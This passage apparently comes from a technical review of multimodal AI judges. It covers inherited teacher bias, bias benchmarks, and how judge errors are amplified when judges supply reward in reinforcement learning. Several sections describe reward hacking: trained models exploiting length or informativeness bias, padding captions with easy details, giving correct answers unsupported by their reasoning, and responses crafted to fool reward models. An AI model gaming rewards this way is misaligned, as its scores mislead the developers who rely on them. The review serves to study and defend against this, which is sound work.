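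Some of this bias comes from the written reasons. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which both teachers had chosen the same response, the judge trained on GPT-4's reasons still scored lower on the bias test, at 18.0% compared with 23.0% for the judge trained on the other teacher's reasons. GPT-4's reasons often praised informativeness and depth, and the judge trained on them sometimes failed to notice that a vivid response was off-topic. In a multimodal judge, the same habit would appear as informativeness bias.

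The correction in the last row uses a second model as an assistant. The assistant first helps filter out pairs with no clear difference in quality, using a reward measure learned from pairs on which it and the teacher agree. It then lists the serious flaws in each response and rewrites the teacher's reasons based on those flaws. Filtering alone raised the judge's accuracy on the bias test from 18.2% to 27.4%, and rewriting the reasons alone raised it to 33.5%. With both steps, accuracy was still below 50%.

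Both multimodal critics were trained on reasons written by GPT models, so they could have the same problem. GPT-4V wrote every response in the Perception Collection, so Prometheus-Vision's training data never compared GPT-4V's responses with another model's. Prometheus-Vision could still have learned GPT-4V's preferences from the reference answers. The human preferences in LLaVA-Critic's training data gave it some protection, but GPT-4o wrote the reasons for those preferences too.

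However, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that text judges showed less bias overall when they were first trained to imitate a teacher model's reasoning than when they learned only its verdicts. GPT-4o was the best of the teachers tested. A judge can therefore pick up useful habits from its teacher as well as the teacher's preferences.

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-Critic's successor with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They kept the 40,000 pairwise preferences but removed GPT-4o's reasons, to avoid "knowledge distillation bias" and have the model develop its own reasoning. Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised average accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks from 61.3% to 68.1%, while imitating the full LLaVA-Critic dataset raised it only to between 61.9% and 62.5%. But about 62% of the preferences still came from GPT-4V's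 ratings, so the model could still inherit bias from them, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the bias fell.

A critic can also favour other models that learned from its teacher. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that text judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The favouritism score averaged 8.9% when the judge and the data-generating model came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family. A critic that inherits GPT-4o's preferences might therefore overrate many open models that learned from GPT-written answers.

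### Which tests could reveal a copied bias

Copying a bias from GPT-4V or GPT-4o raises a critic's correlation with that model, so these correlations cannot be used to detect copied bias. The GPT-graded benchmarks in the preference-learning experiments have the same weakness, since the critic and the grader may have the same bias.

The human comparisons could reveal favouritism towards GPT-4V if the researchers split the results by which model wrote each response. WildVision Arena, for example, has human votes on pairs of responses from different models. If people preferred GPT-4V's response in 60% of its pairs and the critic preferred it in 75%, the 15-point gap would suggest favouritism. Running the same check on the base model before critic training would show how much of the gap came from training. For individual verdicts, Xiong and colleagues report overall accuracy, which can stay the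 same or rise while this gap grows.

Length bias can be checked the same way, by running Chen and colleagues' padding test on both the critic and its teacher. *MM-JudgeBias*, which includes trained critics among its judges, could also expose a bias copied from the teacher, because it doesn't score judges on agreement with a teacher.

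## Are trained critics less biased than general models?

Training a model to judge does not reliably make it less biased. Training usually brings its verdicts closer to those of people or GPT-4o, but trained critics do only modestly better on bias tests than general models of similar age, and one small chart critic became more biased during training. Park and colleagues got the clearest reduction by training a judge on the specific error they wanted to remove. Its error rate on their own test fell from 23.5% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on a general benchmark rose by only about two points.

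To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to compare a critic with the model it started from. Few studies do this.

### Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic on MM-JudgeBias

Lee and colleagues included both early critics in MM-JudgeBias. The table compares them with three general models, and higher values are always better. Of the two middle averages, Bias-Deviation covers tests in which the judge's score should fall, and Bias-Conformity covers tests in which it should stay the same.

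| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Average, score should fall | Average, score should hold | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.872 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.376 | 0.943 | 0.628 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.384 | 0.785 | 0.563 |
| Prometheus-Vision-7B | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.338 | 0.793 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.358 | 0.764 | 0.539 |
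| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.332 | 0.858 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.876 | 0.738 |
| All judges tested | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.529 | 0.868 | 0.679 |

All four critics score below the overall average. LLaVA-Critic does better than Qwen2.5-VL at both sizes. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a newer general model, beats every critic, including one that is nine times its size.

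These results can't show what critic training changed, because neither critic's base model is on the leaderboard. Lee and colleagues write that the critics do better than one would expect of their base models, but they didn't measure this difference. They also conclude that critic training doesn't fix most of the weaknesses.

LLaVA-Critic-72B has the highest average of any judge on the four tests with harmless changes, scoring between 0.926 and 0.974. But it withdraws only about 15% of the possible credit when the image is blacked out. Both results could be because its scores vary little in general. The variance of its scores across samples was 2.6, compared with an average of 6.1 for all judges.

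By contrast, Prometheus-Vision's scores varied more between repeated runs than any other model's. Their variance was 2.4, so two runs on the same input would typically differ by 1.5 to 2 points out of 10. That alone could lower Bias-Conformity to about 0.8, roughly what both versions of Prometheus-Vision scored. Their apparent sensitivity to harmless changes may therefore be mostly random error.

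LLaVA-Critic-7B also rarely declined to give a score. When Lee and colleagues allowed judges to answer "N/A", it did so for 5% of samples with a black image and 20% of samples with neither image nor question. GPT-5 mini and the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B declined to score most samples of the second kind. One likely reason is that every example in LLaVA-Critic's training data came with a score or a preference, so none showed a judge declining.

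Prompts that helped the general models did little to improve the critic's scores. The more elaborate of two prompts told judges to break the task into criteria, inspect the question, image and response in turn, then combine the findings. This raised LLaVA-Critic-7B's black-image score from 0.238 to 0.453, but its average on the harmless changes fell from 0.872 to about 0.74, so its overall score barely changed (0.647 to 0.653). The same prompt raised the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.660 to 0.726. A simpler instruction to check all three inputs raised the scores of both general models but lowered the critic's overall score to 0.600.

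### Higher accuracy and higher bias on charts

MM-JudgeBias's main tests cover single scores, not choices between two responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 small open models on both tasks, using questions about charts and chart captions. LLaVA-Critic-7B was the only trained critic among them. The researchers left out Prometheus-Vision because it needs a particular input format.

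The judges compared responses from two older models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o and the large version of LLaVA-Critic. Ten models have bias results, and the table shows five of them, in percent.

| Judge | Agreement with references, chart questions | Length bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 75.9 | 71.8 | 77.0 |
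| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.9 | 21.5 | 35.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 64.5 | 24.5 | 35.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 60.1 | 21.9 | 42.5 |

LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest agreement of all 13 models, but also the highest length bias of the ten compared on that measure. Its position bias was the third lowest, yet it still changed about two in five verdicts when the responses swapped places. Some of those changes will be random error, as with any flip rate.

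The length figures are harder to interpret. Laskar and colleagues examined whether judges' wrong choices were related to answer length. If the figure is the share of wrong verdicts that favoured the longer response, an unbiased judge would score near 50%, not 0%. Qwen2-VL-7B's 21.5% could then reflect a preference for shorter responses, or wrong verdicts that favoured neither response, such as mistaken ties. On this reading, LLaVA-Critic-7B's 76.4% looks like real length bias, but the other judges' low figures don't show that they were unbiased.

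The agreement figures probably make the critic look better than it is, because one reference judge, GPT-4o, was its teacher and the other was a larger model from the same family. On chart questions, the critic agreed with the larger model 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4o 75.1% of the time. If the reference judges also favour detailed answers, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Zou and colleagues, part of this agreement could come from a shared bias.

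LLaVA-Critic-7B was also poor at judging instruction-following, which is outside its usual criteria. In a separate test on 400 charts, models had to identify which of two responses with similar content followed the instructions on format, length and structure. LLaVA-Critic-7B was right 45.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 93.5% for mPLUG-Owl3-7B. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the critic's training data may have lacked examples of this kind.

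The same group then compared a critic with its own base model, which few studies have done. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on 9,725 judgments from Gemini 1.5 Pro to create ChartJudge-2B.

| Measure | Qwen2-VL-2B | ChartJudge-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with references, chart questions | 54.0% | 61.7% |
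| Verdicts in the required format | 78.9% | 95.9% |
| Average of length and position bias (lower is better) | 63.5% | 79.5% |

Training made the judge agree more with the references but also made it more biased. Label imbalance is unlikely to explain the increase in bias, because the first response was the preferred one in 1,500 training examples and the second in 1,424. Laskar and colleagues suggest that high bias could be a general limitation of fine-tuned judges.

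The increase may be smaller than it looks. About a fifth of the base model's outputs were not in the required format, and an unreadable verdict cannot favour the longer response. Some of the base model's length bias may therefore have been hidden until training made its verdicts readable. The combined figure also doesn't show whether length bias, position bias or both increased.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1 learns from verdicts alone

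Both of these critics learned by imitation. LLaVA-Critic-R1, by Wang and colleagues, instead learned from LLaVA-Critic's preference pairs by reinforcement learning with GRPO. It sees an image, a question and two responses, reasons in its own words, then names the better response or calls a tie. Its reward is

reward = 0.9 × verdict (0 or 1) + 0.1 × format (0 or 1)

A correct verdict in the required format earns 1, and a wrong one in the same format earns 0.1.

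The next table separates the effect of learning to judge from the effect of learning to reason first. "Format reward only" means that the model received no reward for a correct verdict.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Original, told to reason first | 52.1% | 71.8% |
| Format reward only | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 61.5% | 74.7% |
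| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 57.9% | 77.0% |

Nearly half of the 10.8-point gain on VL-RewardBench appeared with the format reward alone, before the model had learned anything about which responses were better. On the other benchmark, the format reward alone lowered accuracy, and the full reward raised it by 2.9 points.

Wang and colleagues also had the critic choose among its own answers. It answered each question 128 times, then compared the answers in pairs until one was left. Across five benchmarks of reasoning and image understanding, a single answer was right 54.9% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer raised this to 58.3%, using the original Qwen model as the judge raised it to 59.4%, and using LLaVA-Critic-R1 raised it to 64.0%. A perfect judge would have reached 93.9%, because at least one of the 128 answers was usually right. The trained critic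 therefore chose better than the original model but still missed most of the possible improvement.

All of these results measure accuracy, not bias. The reward does not protect against biased labels and, unlike MJ1's reward, does not test for consistency after a swap.

Xiong and colleagues' Multi-Crit benchmark provides the closest thing to a bias comparison. LLaVA-Critic-R1 handled conflicting criteria hardly better than its base model, so training had barely changed the model's tendency to favour one response on every criterion.

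### Training on responses with a single visual error

Park and colleagues designed their training data around a particular bias. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, so a judge can often pick the better response from its length, style or logic. Their pairs differ mainly in whether the response describes the image correctly. They built the data in four steps:

1. They took the preferred responses from an existing dataset and kept only those that matched the known correct answer.
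2. A strong vision-language model, such as GPT-5, listed three to six visual details that the answer depended on and the question did not mention.
3. The model rewrote the response with one or more of these details changed, keeping its logic, format and level of detail.
4. It wrote another version with both a visual error and a reasoning error.

Automatic checks removed any altered response that still reached the right answer. The final training set had about 3,000 examples, nearly half of them general questions about images. The rest covered science, mathematics, charts, scanned text and image quality.

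Suppose a photograph shows two pigeons on a path and one on a bench, and the question is how many birds there are.

| Version | Response |
|---|---|
| Correct | Two pigeons are on the path and one is on the bench, so there are three birds. |
| Visual error | Three pigeons are on the path and one is on the bench, so there are four birds. |
| Visual and reasoning errors | Three pigeons are on the path and one is on the bench, so there are two birds. |

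The judge has to rank the responses in this order. Its reward depends on how close it gets:

| Judge's ranking, best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, visual error, both errors | 1 |
| Correct, both errors, visual error | 2/3 |
| Visual error, correct, both errors | 2/3 |
| Visual error, both errors, correct | 1/3 |
| Both errors, correct, visual error | 1/3 |
| Both errors, visual error, correct | 0 |

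Park and colleagues base the reward on edit distance, which measures how many changes it takes to turn one sequence into another. The reward equals the share of the three possible pairs that the judge orders correctly. An output in the wrong format gets 0.

A judge could earn much of this reward without using the image. If it recognised the faulty reasoning and guessed between the other two responses, it would average 5/6. GRPO still gives it a reason to improve, because it compares outputs for the same prompt:

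advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The training program samples five outputs per prompt. Suppose two of them get the full ranking right and earn 1, while three prefer the response with the visual error and earn 2/3. The group average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the correct outputs get an advantage of about +1.2 and the others about −0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a small difference in reward into a strong training signal.

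### What happened to response anchoring

The main experiment started from Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a judge trained on text-only examples. Park and colleagues then tested it on correct responses paired with versions whose only error was visual.

| Type of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge also misread the image when asked directly | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Response anchoring | 14.1% | 7.6% |
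| All errors | 23.5% | 14.3% |

Response anchoring fell by 46% and misperception by 29%, with the drop in anchoring accounting for about 70% of the improvement. Park and colleagues present anchoring as the larger problem in existing judges in their conference slides, and it was still slightly more common than misperception after training.

In one example of anchoring, a table listed eight Nobel Prize winners for Canada and one for Italy in the 1990s. The response being judged gave seven and three, and concluded that Canada had four more. Flex-Judge read the table correctly and calculated a difference of seven, but still called the response accurate and scored it 5 out of 5. The human score was 1. The newly trained judge called the response inaccurate.

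This is the best evidence that critic training can reduce a visual bias, because the two judges differ only in the added training. But the test pairs resemble the training pairs, since both were made by editing visual details in correct responses. The trained judge might have learned to recognise traces that the editing model leaves in its wording. Repeating the test without the images would help rule this out, because a judge that relied on such traces would still do well.

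### How much of the improvement carries over

Park and colleagues also used the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which compares judges' assessments with human preferences on 14 kinds of task. They applied the same training to a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

| Measure | Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, without ties | 62.3% → 64.5% | 66.3% → 69.1% |
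| Pairwise accuracy, with ties | 51.4% → 52.0% | 54.3% → 55.4% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.404 → 0.466 | 0.419 → 0.457 |
| Distance from human rankings (lower is better) | 0.517 → 0.505 | 0.498 → 0.444 |

Flex-Judge's pairwise accuracy rose by 2.2 points, compared with 9.1 points on pairs with only a visual error. Its correlation after training, 0.466, is not comparable with GPT-4o's 0.439, which is the plain average of GPT-4o's correlations on the 14 tasks. Calculated the same way, the trained Flex-Judge's correlation is only 0.35.

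Most of the general improvement did not depend on the special data. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples of each kind:

| Training data and reward | Correlation with human scores | Pairwise accuracy, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% |
| Edited responses, compared in pairs | 0.458 | 64.4% |
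| Edited responses, ranked in threes | 0.476 | 64.8% |

Ordinary preference pairs produced 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained in pairwise accuracy. This experiment covered only the general benchmark, so it does not show whether ordinary pairs would also have reduced response anchoring.

The judge may have applied its new skill and still gained little on the general benchmark, because many human preferences depend on helpfulness or clarity, which better visual checking cannot help it judge. A 2.2-point gain would be expected if about a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were decided by a single visual error, and the training helped as much on those pairs as in the special test and not at all on the rest. The benchmark is also a weak test of image use, since Zou and colleagues found that judges do almost as well on it without the images.

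The skill seems to transfer better to some kinds of images than to others. Flex-Judge's pairwise accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.3% on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, but fell from 65.1% to 62.2% on web pages and from 56.4% to 54.6% on charts. Charts made up only 7% of the training data. Park and colleagues also report that the judge struggles with very fine details, complex spatial relations and long chains of reasoning.

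The training may do little to reduce informativeness bias, because the edited responses are as detailed as the correct ones, so the judge never has to choose a short, correct response over a more detailed, false one. One example is encouraging, though. When asked how many miles per gallon a city bus gets, a model replied that the photograph did not show this, and human annotators gave the reply 4 out of 5. Flex-Judge agreed that the photograph lacked the information but gave the reply a 2 because it did not include a number. After the training, the judge described the reply as accurate and relevant. Measuring the change properly would require a set of response pairs in which the less informative response is the correct one.

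## What happens when these judges supply the training signal?

A model trained against a judge learns whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong, so a bias that barely changes a leaderboard can substantially change the model's behavior. The clearest example is image captioning, where training with a judge that gave each caption a single score made captions shorter and left more of the image undescribed. Rewards based on separate claims largely avoided this and let developers choose how to balance invented details against missing ones. In a broader test on questions about images, rubric rewards beat training on verifiable answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

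### Why training magnifies a bias

Suppose that 10% of a model's captions contain an invented detail, and that a judge scoring from 0 to 1 gives these captions 0.1 too much. In an evaluation, the error raises the model's average score by only 0.01. In training, the model keeps writing new captions, and each update makes the overpaid kind more common. Developers often limit this drift by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the two kinds of caption would otherwise earn the same reward, training that maximises the reward minus the penalty ends with

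odds of the favoured kind = its odds before training × e^(b/β)

where b is the judge's bonus and β is the strength of the penalty. With b = 0.1 and β = 0.05, invented details spread from 10% of captions to 45%. With β = 0.02, they reach 94%. Without a penalty, nothing in the reward stops them short of 100%.

GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within a group, which can make the size of a judge's bonus irrelevant. If a judge gives the same undeserved bonus to two of eight equally good captions, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.002.

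Random errors don't have this effect, because they favour different captions each time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* similarly says that an imperfect check adds noise when the responses are fixed, but that a systematic error becomes an incentive once a model trains on the result.

Length and informativeness bias are a greater danger in training than position bias, because a model can write longer or more detailed responses but can't choose where its response appears in the prompt. If the training program randomises the order, position bias makes the reward less accurate without favouring any kind of response. LLaVA-Critic's preference training may be a mild case of a model exploiting length or informativeness bias, since scores rose on GPT-graded benchmarks but hardly moved on tests with fixed answers.

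### Rewarding captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write long captions. The judge sees the image, the model's caption and a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. As in DeltaRubric, the judge starts with the points where the two captions differ. It then checks both versions of each point against the image, so it doesn't assume the reference is right. For each error, it names the type and assigns one of three severity levels. An invented detail normally gets the highest level (default penalty 1.6), an omission the middle one (1.25) and a fault of style the lowest (1).

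Suppose a photograph shows two pigeons and a blue bicycle beside a park bench:

| Point of difference | Model's caption | Reference caption | Model's penalty | Reference's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the bicycle | Red | Blue | 1.6 | 0 |
| Pigeons | Not mentioned | Two | 1.25 | 0 |
| Litter bin (there is none) | Not mentioned | One | 0 | 1.6 |

*ClaimDiff-RL* offers two ways to turn these penalties into a reward. Let M be the model's total penalty, R the reference's total and D the number of differences.

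relative reward = ½ − ½ × (M − R) / (1.6 × D)

actor-only reward = 1 − M / (1.6 × D)

"Actor" is the term for the model in training. The next table shows how the rewards change if the model revises its caption.

| Model's caption | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Leaves out the bicycle's colour | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Gives the right colour | 0.55 | 0.61 |
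| Keeps the wrong colour but adds three true details that the reference lacks | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Leaving out the colour earns slightly more than getting it wrong, and getting it right earns more still. But the last row shows that a model can make its mistakes count for less by adding easy details, as it can when the score is the share of true claims.

*ClaimDiff-RL* includes several defences against such reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The judge counts repetition as an error. If it finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, so a very short caption can't earn a high reward by giving the judge nothing to compare. The training program also counts hedges such as "possibly" and "might be". It allows one for every 90 words, and each extra one cuts the reward by about 10%. The trained model used 0.89 hedges per 100 words with this penalty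 and 1.75 without it.

### The trade-off between invention and omission

The experiments first trained Qwen3-VL-32B to imitate Gemini 3 Pro's captions, then trained it on 10,000 images with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. A separate test used 160 images with human-written captions and counted two kinds of error: claims that the image contradicts, and facts in the human caption that the model left out. The table shows how results with the relative reward depend on the penalties, before the penalty for hedging was added.

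| Penalties for minor, medium and major errors | Inventions per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

From the first row to the last, inventions fell by about two for each additional omission. The best setting depends on the purpose, so a developer of medical captions might choose the last row and a developer of image search the first. Counting omissions and inventions separately lets developers see how much one rises as the other falls, and choose accordingly.

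In the comparison runs, the judge gave each whole caption a single score from 0 to 10, with or without the reference. Inventions fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and omissions rose, most of all when the judge had no reference. A single score doesn't show this trade-off. The next table shows the effect on two other sets of tests. All the runs started from the model that had learned to imitate Gemini's captions.

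| Training | Captioning benchmark, average | Counting objects in captions | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Whole-caption score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| Whole-caption score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 61.3 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

Training made the captions less detailed, which is surprising because judges usually favour the more detailed response. Here the grading prompt told the judge to penalise inventions more than omissions and not to reward length, so the easiest way to score well was to include less. The comparison therefore partly reflects the prompt, and a whole-caption prompt that penalised omissions more heavily might have done better. *ClaimDiff-RL* also penalises inventions more than omissions, but it sets the ratio numerically.

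Gemini 3 Pro was both the training judge and the judge in the 160-image test, so the trained model may have learned to avoid the errors that Gemini notices. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and accepted 87%. When GPT-5.2 judged the same test, its counts of inventions correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for the model before reinforcement learning, but only at about 0.46 for the two trained versions. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the remaining errors being subtler. The drop could also have occurred because training shifted the captions towards errors that Gemini misses. More human labels on the trained model's captions would help distinguish the two explanations.

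### Leaving the checkable criteria to a program

Every reward in *ClaimDiff-RL* depends on a model's verdict. RLR3, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, gives part of the work to ordinary code. Several leading models draft a rubric for each training question, and a further step merges the drafts. Each criterion then follows one of two routes:

1. **Checkable criteria.** A language model copies the relevant value out of the response, and a fixed program compares it with the correct value. The language model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that instead. The programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image.
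2. **Other criteria.** The same language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the response, the criterion and a written reference, and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

Either a program or a judge checks each criterion, and neither uses the image. Suppose the question is how many birds a photograph shows, and the answer is three. A language model would find the number in the response, and the program would check that it equals three. The judge might decide whether the response explains that one of the birds is on the bench. Programs handled 61% of the criteria in the reward model's training data.

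Like *PerceptionRubrics*, RLR3 uses a gate to stop small details from making up for a central mistake. The reward is zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. RLR3 also stretches scores that bunch together. A transcription with one mistake might score 0.99 and another with ten mistakes 0.92, which is a small difference. If these are the best and worst in their group and both pass the threshold, their scores become 1 and 0.5.

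The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three open datasets, once with a reward based only on verifiable final answers and once with RLR3. The table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, counting, documents and general questions. The model scored 73.5 before training.

| Training data | Verifiable answers only | RLR3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
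| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from the verifiable answers, and the rubrics added a smaller, consistent gain. Results on individual benchmarks varied more. With ViRL, one counting score rose from 87.3 to 93.2, and with DeepVision, a mathematical reasoning score fell from 80.0 to 76.4. The researchers also used these 15 benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates both methods' scores. RLR3 held its gains over more of the training run, whereas scores with verifiable answers alone often levelled off or declined.

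### Why hiding the image can help

The researchers audited RLR3's reward model for errors that a model could exploit, using 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately abnormal ones. Some of the abnormal responses reasoned through the problem but never gave a final answer. Others were irrelevant, plausible but wrong, or written to fool the reward model. For three of these kinds, the table shows the percentage of responses that got credit they didn't deserve.

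| Version of the reward model | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLR3 | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden, including correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary responses, the four versions are almost equal, and the one without a checking program ranks first. A developer relying on an accuracy benchmark would therefore have no reason to prefer the standard version. The differences appear only on responses that are rare in a benchmark but that a model could learn to produce during training.

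The reward model did slightly worse when it was shown the image, although judges elsewhere go wrong by ignoring the image. An ordinary judge needs the image to decide whether a response is true, but in RLR3 the rubric already contains the correct facts, and the judge only has to check whether the response states them. A judge that sees the image probably works out the answer itself and then credits the response with it. In the bird example, it might count three birds and record "three" for a response that never gave a number.

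The effect is small, at 2.6 points for responses with no final answer and about 1 point or less for the other kinds. The audit tests only the reward model, so it doesn't show how far a model trained with it would exploit the difference. *RuCL* (2026), another method that trains on rubrics, makes the opposite choice and gives the judge the image as well as the correct answer in its prompt.

As in *PerceptionRubrics*, a judge that can't see the image can't detect mistakes in the rubric, so a model trained with that judge would learn them. Even the standard version gave undeserved credit for 18% of the attacks. The 95% accuracy figure is also limited, because its reference labels came from votes by leading models, and the reward model may have learned their shared errors.

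### Right answers with inconsistent reasoning

A model can exploit whatever a code-based check of its final answer ignores, even though such a check seems safe from judge bias. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured one such gap by counting how often a model's final answer was correct although its reasoning led to a different one. "Strict accuracy" excludes these cases. All the trained versions below started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the figures are averages over five benchmarks.

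| Training reward | Ordinary accuracy | Strict accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Correct answers only | 53.8% | 47.1% | 6.7% |
| Correct answers and a judge without a rubric | 53.1% | 49.4% | 3.7% |
| Correct answers and a judge with a rubric | 55.3% | 53.2% | 2.0% |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy but nearly doubled the share of correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. This is direct evidence that optimisation worsens problems that the reward doesn't check for, although the reward here came from a fixed answer check rather than a judge.

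AutoRubric builds its rubrics from the solutions of the model being trained. The model attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, a language model lists the steps they share, and these steps become the criteria. A text-only judge then rewards each new solution according to the proportion of these steps it contains. The method needs no stronger model to write the solutions, but it can turn a mistake that many successful attempts share into a requirement. It produced rubrics for 67% of the training problems, and judging made each training step take about 40% longer. Strict accuracy measures only whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer, not whether every visual claim is true.

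*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks visual claims more directly. Gemini 3 Pro wrote roughly seven criteria for each of 50,248 training examples, covering what the image shows, whether the reasoning follows and whether the response obeys the instructions. Some criteria describe likely hallucinations, and a response that contains one gets no credit for the answer or the other criteria. A larger Qwen model then marks each response without access to the image.

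The method also tries to reward the relevant part of a response by applying the reward for each criterion only to the text up to the end of the sentence that satisfies it. On four benchmarks of general and academic knowledge, average accuracy was 66.3% with rewards for answers alone, 67.7% with rubric scores for the whole response and 68.0% with the more targeted rewards, so most of the gain came from the criteria. On seven benchmarks of mathematics, charts and logic, the full method improved on answer-only training by only 0.5 points.

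These are accuracy scores, so they show only indirectly whether responses became more faithful to the image. Tian and colleagues also warn of bias within a model family, because a Qwen judge scored a Qwen model. Training could strengthen any preference the judge has for Qwen's style.

### Training models that produce images

For image generators, the judge usually compares two pictures made from the same prompt. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (unrelated to AutoRubric), the generator makes two images, a fixed judge uses the merged rubric to pick the better one, and training makes the generator more likely to produce images like the winner and less likely to produce images like the loser.

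*Auto-Rubric as Reward* also found that rubrics removed most of the judges' position bias only when they were based on human preferences. It measured this bias as the gap between a judge's preferences in the two presentation orders. Without a rubric, the gap was 30.2–34.6, depending on the judge. Rubrics that a model wrote without human examples reduced it only to 27.8–31.6, while rubrics based on human preferences reduced it to 8.9–10.3.

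The next table shows how training affected two generators when each of three models served as the judge. FLUX.1-dev creates images from text, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 edits existing ones.

| Judge used in training | FLUX.1-dev on GenEval (0 to 1) | FLUX.1-dev on DPG-Bench (0 to 100) | Qwen-Image-Edit on GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.66 | 83.8 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.74 | 85.0 | 7.66 |
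| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 85.4 | 7.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 85.8 | 7.85 |

More accurate judges produced better generators on all three benchmarks, although the gains in editing were small. The baselines were the original generators, so these comparisons combine the effect of the rubric with the effect of preference training in general. Training the same generator with the same judge but no rubric would separate the two effects.

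Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, instead train a judge to write a new rubric for every prompt. The judge chooses what to assess, assigns weights that add up to 1 and describes what each score from 0 to 4 means. It then scores both images and picks the one with the higher weighted total. Suppose the request is to paint a bicycle blue and change nothing else:

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
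|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle is blue | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| The rest is unchanged | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Image quality | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Image B wins, but if the first two weights were 0.6 and 0.2, Image A would win by 3.4 to 3.2 with the same scores. A judge can therefore assess every criterion correctly and still be biased in how it weights them.

To create training examples, Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro about 62,500 pairs of images along with the human verdicts, and had it write rubrics and scores that led to those verdicts. Their judges first imitated these examples. GRPO then rewarded them for matching the reference scores on each criterion, with a heavy penalty for preferring the wrong image. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 9-billion-parameter versions improved as follows:

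| Stage | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 66.9% | 64.4% |
| After imitation | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| After GRPO | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 74.4% | 74.9% |

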